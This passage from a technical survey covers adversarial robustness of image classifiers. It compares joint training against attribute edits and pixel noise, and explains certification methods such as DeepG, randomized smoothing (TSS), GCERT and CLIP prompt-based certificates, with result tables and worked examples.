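Training on attribute changes or noise alone doesn't protect against the other, so Gao and colleagues train on both at once. For each batch, they run their joint attack, which searches for the worst combination of attribute value and noise pattern. They also make two copies of each picture with random attribute values and different noise. The noise comes from a network that trains alongside the classifier. It learns to cause errors, and an extra term in its loss encourages varied patterns so that the classifier doesn't just memorise one. The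 classifier learns from the original pictures, the random copies and the pictures produced by the joint attack.

The table shows the lowest accuracy that any of seven attacks left.

| Trained on | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CelebA | Prostate tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 1.18% | 0.93% | 7.75% | 0.14% |
| Attribute changes | 2.19% | 1.89% | 34.15% | 4.02% |
| PGD noise | 67.44% | 53.71% | 50.41% | 30.30% |
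| PGD noise and random attribute values | 75.81% | 69.82% | 55.27% | 40.71% |
| Joint attack | 85.72% | 79.96% | 89.10% | 61.83% |

Joint training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by at most 1.4 points, and accuracy under the attribute attack was at most two points lower than with attribute training alone. On these small datasets, there is no sign of a trade-off between the two kinds of robustness.

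The figures are less reliable than they look. Under separate pixel attacks, the jointly trained tissue classifier kept 85.33% accuracy with PGD but only 62.07% with the Carlini-Wagner attack, so a stronger attack could probably lower it further. The noise limits were also small. When Gao and colleagues raised ε on the portraits from 0.01 to 0.03, accuracy under the joint attack fell from 89.10% to 45.30%.

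Pixel robustness at the usual limit of 8/255 comes with a larger loss of accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network that Engstrom and colleagues trained on noise reached only 80.21% accuracy on unaltered pictures, 12 points below the ordinary network, whereas worst-of-10 training on rotations and shifts lowered accuracy by about one point. The argument about overlapping sets would predict this difference. Anyone who wants both kinds of protection on natural photographs should therefore expect most of the accuracy loss to come from the protection against noise.

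## Proving that no change in a range alters the prediction

Every accuracy figure for the trained classifiers came from an attack, so it is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. The network may still fail at angles between those a grid search tests, and a finer grid only narrows the gaps. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) point out in *TSS* that no grid can list every angle, because angles vary continuously. A certificate proves that the label stays the same at every angle in the range.

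A classifier's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly and that have such a proof. It is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy.

Most proofs enclose all the changed pictures in a simpler set and then show that the network labels everything in that set correctly. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023) explain in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* that a method is sound if it certifies only pictures that the network labels correctly under every allowed change, and complete if it certifies all such pictures. Most methods are sound but incomplete, because the enclosing set also contains pictures that no allowed change produces. If the network mislabels one of those, the proof fails, even though the network may be right on every picture that the changes do produce.

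### Two lines around every pixel

Balunović, Baader and colleagues, in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe DeepG, a 2019 system for changes that have a formula. It cuts the allowed range into pieces. For each piece and each pixel, it finds one straight line that stays below the pixel's brightness at every angle and another that stays above it. Their worked example follows one pixel of a handwritten digit over rotations φ between 0 and 45 degrees (0 and 0.785 radians):

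1. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians the pixel's brightness is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. Linear programming finds the line that stays below all five values and is as close to them as possible on average, which is 1.07 − 0.9φ.
2. Between the sampled angles, this line may rise above the true brightness. DeepG cuts the piece into small intervals, measures the overshoot in the middle of each, and adds the steepest possible slope times half the interval's width. It keeps dividing the interval with the highest total until the answer is accurate to 0.02. The overshoot here is at most 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10.
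3. Lowering the line by 0.10 gives 0.97 − 0.9φ, which stays below the brightness at every angle in the piece.

GeoRobust's estimated limits use the steepest slope that its search measured. DeepG instead computes an upper bound on the slope across all angles in the interval, so its result is a proof.

A simpler enclosure would record only the lowest and highest brightness of each pixel, so it would include pictures in which one pixel has the value it takes at 5 degrees and its neighbour has the value it takes at 40. Lines exclude most of these mixtures because they tie all the pixels to the same φ. A separate program, DeepPoly, carries the lines through the network layer by layer and computes a lower limit on the correct label's score and an upper limit on every other score. The picture is certified if the lower limit is above all the upper limits in every piece of the range.

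The table gives results for small convolutional networks, with 9,618 neurons for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 45,216 for CIFAR-10. The last three columns are shares of the pictures the network classified correctly before any change.

| Allowed change | Accuracy, unaltered | Fooled by 100 random tries | Certified with ranges per pixel | Certified with DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 99.1% | 0.0% | 7.1% | 87.8% |
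| MNIST, shifts up to 2 pixels | 99.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 77.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, scaling up to 20% | 91.4% | 11.2% | 19.1% | 70.8% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 71.2% | 10.8% | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 2° and shear up to 2% | 68.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 54.2% |

The figures for CIFAR-10 rotation are consistent with a test on 74 correctly classified pictures. The random attack fooled 8 of them and DeepG certified 65, which leaves one undecided. On MNIST rotation, DeepG certified 86 of 98 pictures and the attack fooled none, which leaves 12 undecided. The network was robust on those 12 too, but the proof was too loose to establish it. When Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, cut the range into pieces of 1 degree instead of 6, all 98 were certified.

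Training affects how easy a network is to certify as well as how robust it is. On MNIST shifts, after training on random shifts alone, the random attack succeeded on 4.0% of pictures and DeepG certified 46.5%. Adding PGD noise to the training lowered the attack's success to 1.0% and raised the certified share to 77.0%. Noise training does little against shifts by itself (20.2% certified), but it helps here because the gap between the two lines acts like a small amount of noise on every pixel.

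### Faster proofs and larger networks

Balunović and colleagues also certified two larger CIFAR-10 networks, but only for rotations of up to 2 degrees. For a network with 312,000 neurons and 83.8% accuracy, they certified 91.1% of the correctly classified pictures, taking 528 seconds per picture. For one with 558,000 neurons, they certified 82.2% of the correctly classified pictures, taking 1,652 seconds per picture. The second network's accuracy was only 40.2%, so they certified about a third of all pictures for it.

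Cohen and colleagues sped up the construction of the lines in a version called Super-DeepG. They prove that the best line for a set of samples always touches at least one of them. Their program can therefore try each sampled point, use a formula to find the best slope through it, and keep the best line. A graphics processor can do this for every pixel at once. For MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees, the time per picture fell from 211 seconds to 0.40 seconds. Part of that gain comes from the hardware, since the original DeepG ran on a CPU.

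On CIFAR-10, Super-DeepG certified 65% of all pictures for rotations of up to 10 degrees, taking 1.9 seconds per picture. The network classified 74% correctly without rotation. FGV, a faster method that uses brightness ranges, certified only 23% on the same network, even when it split the rotation range into pieces two millionths of a degree wide. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, Super-DeepG certified 18% of pictures for rotations of up to 5 degrees, using a network with no special training for rotation.

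### Voting over random transformations

TSS (transformation-specific smoothing) replaces the classifier instead of analysing its layers. The replacement takes a majority vote over randomly transformed copies of the picture, like the one Engstrom and colleagues used. The certificate applies to this vote and not to the original network, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to classify with the vote.

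Suppose the random changes are shifts along one axis, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Shifting a picture by 3 pixels and then by 4 is the same as shifting it by 7. An attacker who moves the picture first therefore only moves the centre of the bell curve, and a small move can change the vote only a little. If the winning label has probability at least p_A and every other label has probability at most p_B, the vote cannot change for any shift smaller than

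σ/2 · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 5 pixels, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, this gives 5/2 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 6.4 pixels.

p_A cannot be computed exactly and has to be estimated from a sample, so the proof has a stated risk of error. If 100 random versions all receive the same label, the strongest conclusion at a 0.1% risk is that p_A is at least 0.933. The certified range then cannot exceed 1.5σ, however robust the network is.

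Li, Rimanic and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once with another setting. Shifts, Gaussian blur, and changes in brightness and contrast all qualify. The team tried several distributions for the random settings and found that an exponential distribution gives better certificates for blur than a bell curve.

Rotating a picture by 10 degrees and then by 20 does not give the same result as rotating it once by 30 degrees, because interpolating the pixels twice blurs them more. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, identified this as the obstacle to certifying rotations with randomized smoothing. They offered three defences, whose guarantees differ in how they bound the interpolation error. The weakest guarantee is heuristic, another holds for the distribution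 of pictures, and the strongest holds for the individual picture. For the strongest, they compute the inverse of the transformation to limit what the original could have been when only the rotated picture is available.

TSS also uses a grid, but it proves what happens between the grid points. It rotates the picture to many angles across the range and uses a bound on the slope to limit how far any other rotation can be from the nearest grid point. It then certifies a small ball of pixel changes around each grid point. If every rotation is within 0.3 of a grid point and every ball has a radius of at least 0.5, the balls cover the whole range.

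TSS certified 30.4% of ImageNet photographs against rotations of up to 30 degrees, the first nontrivial result on images of that size. The best defended ImageNet network of Engstrom and colleagues kept 56.45% accuracy under a grid search that included shifts as well as rotations. The classifiers differ, so the gap is only a rough indication of how many images withstand attacks but cannot yet be certified.

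### Proofs along a learned editor's codes

A smile or a snowfall has no formula from which to derive lines, so the proof has to use a learned editor. If G is the editor's decoder, z the picture's code and v the direction for smiling, the edited pictures are G(z + t·v) for t between 0 and some limit T, and their codes lie on a straight segment. Feeding the decoder's output into the classifier produces one longer network, and the proof must show that this network's label stays the same along the segment.

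If each unit in a network outputs either zero or a linear function of its input, we can determine exactly whether the prediction changes anywhere on the line segment between two images. The scores along the segment are linear except for kinks where a unit switches. Suppose t is the position along the segment and the margin between the correct label and its rival is 1 − 3 · max(0, t − 0.5). The margin is 1 up to the kink at t = 0.5, then falls to zero at t = 0.83, so checking two linear pieces covers every value of t. ExactLine uses this method, and ApproxLine, which Mirman and colleagues published in 2021, extended it to the codes of a generative model.

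Yuan and colleagues argue that an arbitrary segment of codes is not enough, because the pictures along it may change in unintended ways. Their 2023 system, GCERT, requires the editor to have two properties. The first is independence, which means that different attributes correspond to perpendicular directions, so closing the eyes does not also change the hair. The second is continuity, which means that a small move along a direction makes a small change, so all the versions of an edit lie on one segment. With both properties, GCERT can give sound and complete certificates for edits such as weather, artistic style, and open or closed eyes, using computation that grows polynomially with the width of the network instead of exponentially. For rotations and similar changes, its set of pictures is about 60% tighter than the best earlier enclosures.

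The verification is complete only over the images that the editor can generate. A proof about the classifier cannot show whether those images include a real smile on this particular face, though Wong and Kolter's tests of learned sets try to check this. The editor must also reconstruct the original photograph from its code, and any error means that the certificate starts from a slightly different image. A tighter set for rotation is therefore an advantage only if it leaves out no real rotation, whereas DeepG's enclosure is looser but cannot leave any out.

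### Moving between two text prompts

*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, June 2026) presents a method for CLIP that does not use an editor. CLIP turns each picture and caption into an embedding, a vector of length 1, and gives a picture the label whose caption has the most similar embedding.

To certify a classifier's prediction for a photograph of gyoza against changes that make the gyoza more triangular, the method takes the embeddings of two captions, such as "a photo of gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". These embeddings span a plane. The photograph's embedding splits into a part inside the plane, with length r, and a remainder outside it. The method keeps the remainder fixed and rotates the part inside the plane by an angle φ towards the "triangular" caption.

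If u₁ and u₂ are the caption embeddings of two labels, the margin between them at angle φ is

A · cos φ + B · sin φ + C.

The margin between two labels is A cos φ + B sin φ + C, where A and B are r times the similarity of u₁ − u₂ to the plane's two axes, and C is its similarity to the fixed remainder. The label can change only where such a margin is zero, and trigonometry gives those angles exactly. For example, if A = 0.3, B = −0.4 and C = 0.1, the margin is 0.5 · cos(φ + 53.1°) + 0.1, which reaches zero at φ = 48.4°. If the photograph starts at 20° and the target caption lies at 60°, the label holds for the first 71% of the way. Repeating this for every pair of labels gives every point at which the prediction can change.

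For the photograph in their example, the prediction stays "gyoza" up to 0.77 of the way to "triangular" and then changes to "samosa". On the way to "soft" it changes to "dumplings" at 0.63, and on the way to "on a plate" it never changes.

The calculation is exact, but it uses no picture after the first step. It assumes that similarity to a caption measures how triangular the food looks, and that a photograph of more triangular gyoza would have the embedding that the turn produces. To allow for a mismatch, Yang, Montague and colleagues introduce a budget δ, the largest distance between the embeddings of a picture and a matching caption. The label is then safe wherever the margin exceeds δ times the distance between u₁ and u₂.

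They did not measure δ and only tried a range of values. The embeddings have length 1, so the margin can never exceed the distance between u₁ and u₂, and the method certifies nothing when δ is 1 or more. A δ of 1 corresponds to a similarity of 0.5, and CLIP usually scores a photograph and its own caption well below that, so setting δ to the actual mismatch would leave no certificate.

Their empirical evidence is more encouraging, though mixed. They arranged pictures in order of increasing change, fitted a path through the embeddings, and compared the share of that path on which the label held with the share given by their text-based method. For the colour of real cars, the two shares differed by 11.3 percentage points on average, against 32.8 when a straight line between two pictures replaced the text-based method. For the viewpoint of real aircraft, the difference was 26.8 points against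 31.9. For aircraft backgrounds, the text-based method did slightly worse than the straight line, at 14.9 points against 13.0. The comparison is partly circular because CLIP had put the real photographs in order.

### Noise shaped by similar pictures

Niazi and colleagues (November 2026) use a vote, as TSS does, but base the random changes on the data. For each photograph they find the 500 most similar pictures and work out the directions in which these vary and by how much. They add large noise along directions with a lot of variation and none along the rest. If the certified radius is 0.5 and the variance is 4 along one direction and 0.01 along another, the certificate extends 0.5 × √4 = 1 along the first and 0.5 × √0.01 = 0.05 along the second.

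They tested a smile-recognition network on 100 CelebA portraits, with 100 votes per portrait. The table gives certified accuracy. In the middle two columns, the noise has the same overall size as theirs.

| Noise level σ | Ordinary noise on all pixels | Same size, all pixels | Same size, only the neighbours' directions | Shaped by the neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
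| 0.5 | 45% | 80% | 89% | 91% |
| 1.0 | 45% | 47% | 82% | 86% |

The main comparison, 86% with 45%, is unfair because at σ = 1 ordinary noise is more than six times as large overall. The 45% is also misleading because the vote comes out as "not smiling" for nearly everyone. With equal amounts of noise, most of the gain comes from restricting the noise to the neighbours' directions, and shaping it within them adds only about four points.

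The certified region is very thin because a portrait has 150,528 pixel values and the neighbours span fewer than 500 directions, so a faint pixel attack would almost always fall outside it. The region may also contain pictures that should be classified differently. Niazi and colleagues note that their noise produces altered smiles, which can change the correct answer for a smile classifier. They also acknowledge that finding similar pictures by pixel distance suits aligned portraits better than ordinary photographs. Certifying one portrait took about 20 seconds to four minutes, depending mostly on the search for neighbours.

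### Counting flipped concepts

*Interpretable but Fragile?* (September 2026) reports certificates for an ordinary ResNet-50 and for a version that predicts concepts first. The images come from a generator that takes a code and a list of yes-or-no concepts, such as a bird's markings. One certificate adds noise to the code and uses the same formula as TSS. The other flips each concept at random and proves how many flips the vote can withstand.

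Suppose each concept flips with a probability of 10% and the winning label gets 95% of the votes. If an attacker flips one concept, the share of samples with its original value falls from 90% to 10%. In the worst case, the 95% consists of all the samples with the original value and half of the others. After the attack, these make up 10% + 45% = 55% of the samples, which is still a majority, so the prediction is certified against one flip. With two flips, the label's worst-case share drops to 15% and the proof fails.

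Each test used 200 generated pictures with 1,000 random samples each and an error risk of 5%. On a dataset of 200 bird species with 15 concepts, the ordinary classifier generally had a larger certified radius than the concept version for noise on the code, and a similar or larger one for flipped concepts. On an easier task with ten classes and 18 concepts, both voted correctly on every picture under noise on the code, and their radii were almost identical. Predicting concepts first gave no consistent gain in certified robustness.

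Random changes without any vote gave the same ranking on the birds. Swapping five concepts changed the ordinary classifier's label for 77.7% of pictures and the concept version's for 80.1%. Changing five of 15 markings may turn a bird into another species, so some of the new labels were probably correct. The test also used only pictures on which both classifiers agreed, and none were real photographs.

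### What each proof covers and what it costs

| Method | What is proved | Which pictures | Cost per picture | Size reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG and Super-DeepG | the network's label is constant | every exact rotation, shift, scaling or shear in the range | 0.1 seconds to 40 minutes | 558,000 neurons at 2°; TinyImageNet at 5° |
| TSS | the vote is constant, with a small risk of error | exact transformations | many runs of the network, also in use | ImageNet at 30° |
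| GCERT | the label is constant along a segment of codes | what the editor can make | polynomial in network width | image classifiers, face recognition and driving networks |
| Two text prompts | the exact points where the label changes | none, only embeddings | one equation per pair of labels | CLIP |
| Noise shaped by neighbours | the vote is constant, with a 0.1% risk of error | blends of variations among similar pictures | 20 seconds to 4 minutes | ResNet-18 on portraits |
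| Flipped concepts | the vote is constant, with a 5% risk of error | what the generator can make | 1,000 generated pictures | ResNet-50 |

For explicit mechanisms such as rotation, DeepG's enclosure contains every image that the program can produce, so its typical error is failing to certify a network whose prediction never changes in the range. Splitting the range into narrower pieces can correct this. Methods for learned mechanisms can make the opposite error. A learned editor may be unable to produce the real smile on which the network fails, and the network will then be certified anyway. More computation does not help, because the proof covers only the images that the editor can produce.

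Network size also limits these methods. DeepG has to follow its lines through every layer, and the enclosure gets looser with depth. Voting needs only the network's labels, which is why it reached ImageNet photographs and much wider rotations, but it has to run the network many times for each answer. The text-prompt method takes almost no computation on a model of any size because it does not analyze the image encoder, but for the same reason it proves nothing about how the encoder would respond to a real photograph of triangular gyoza.
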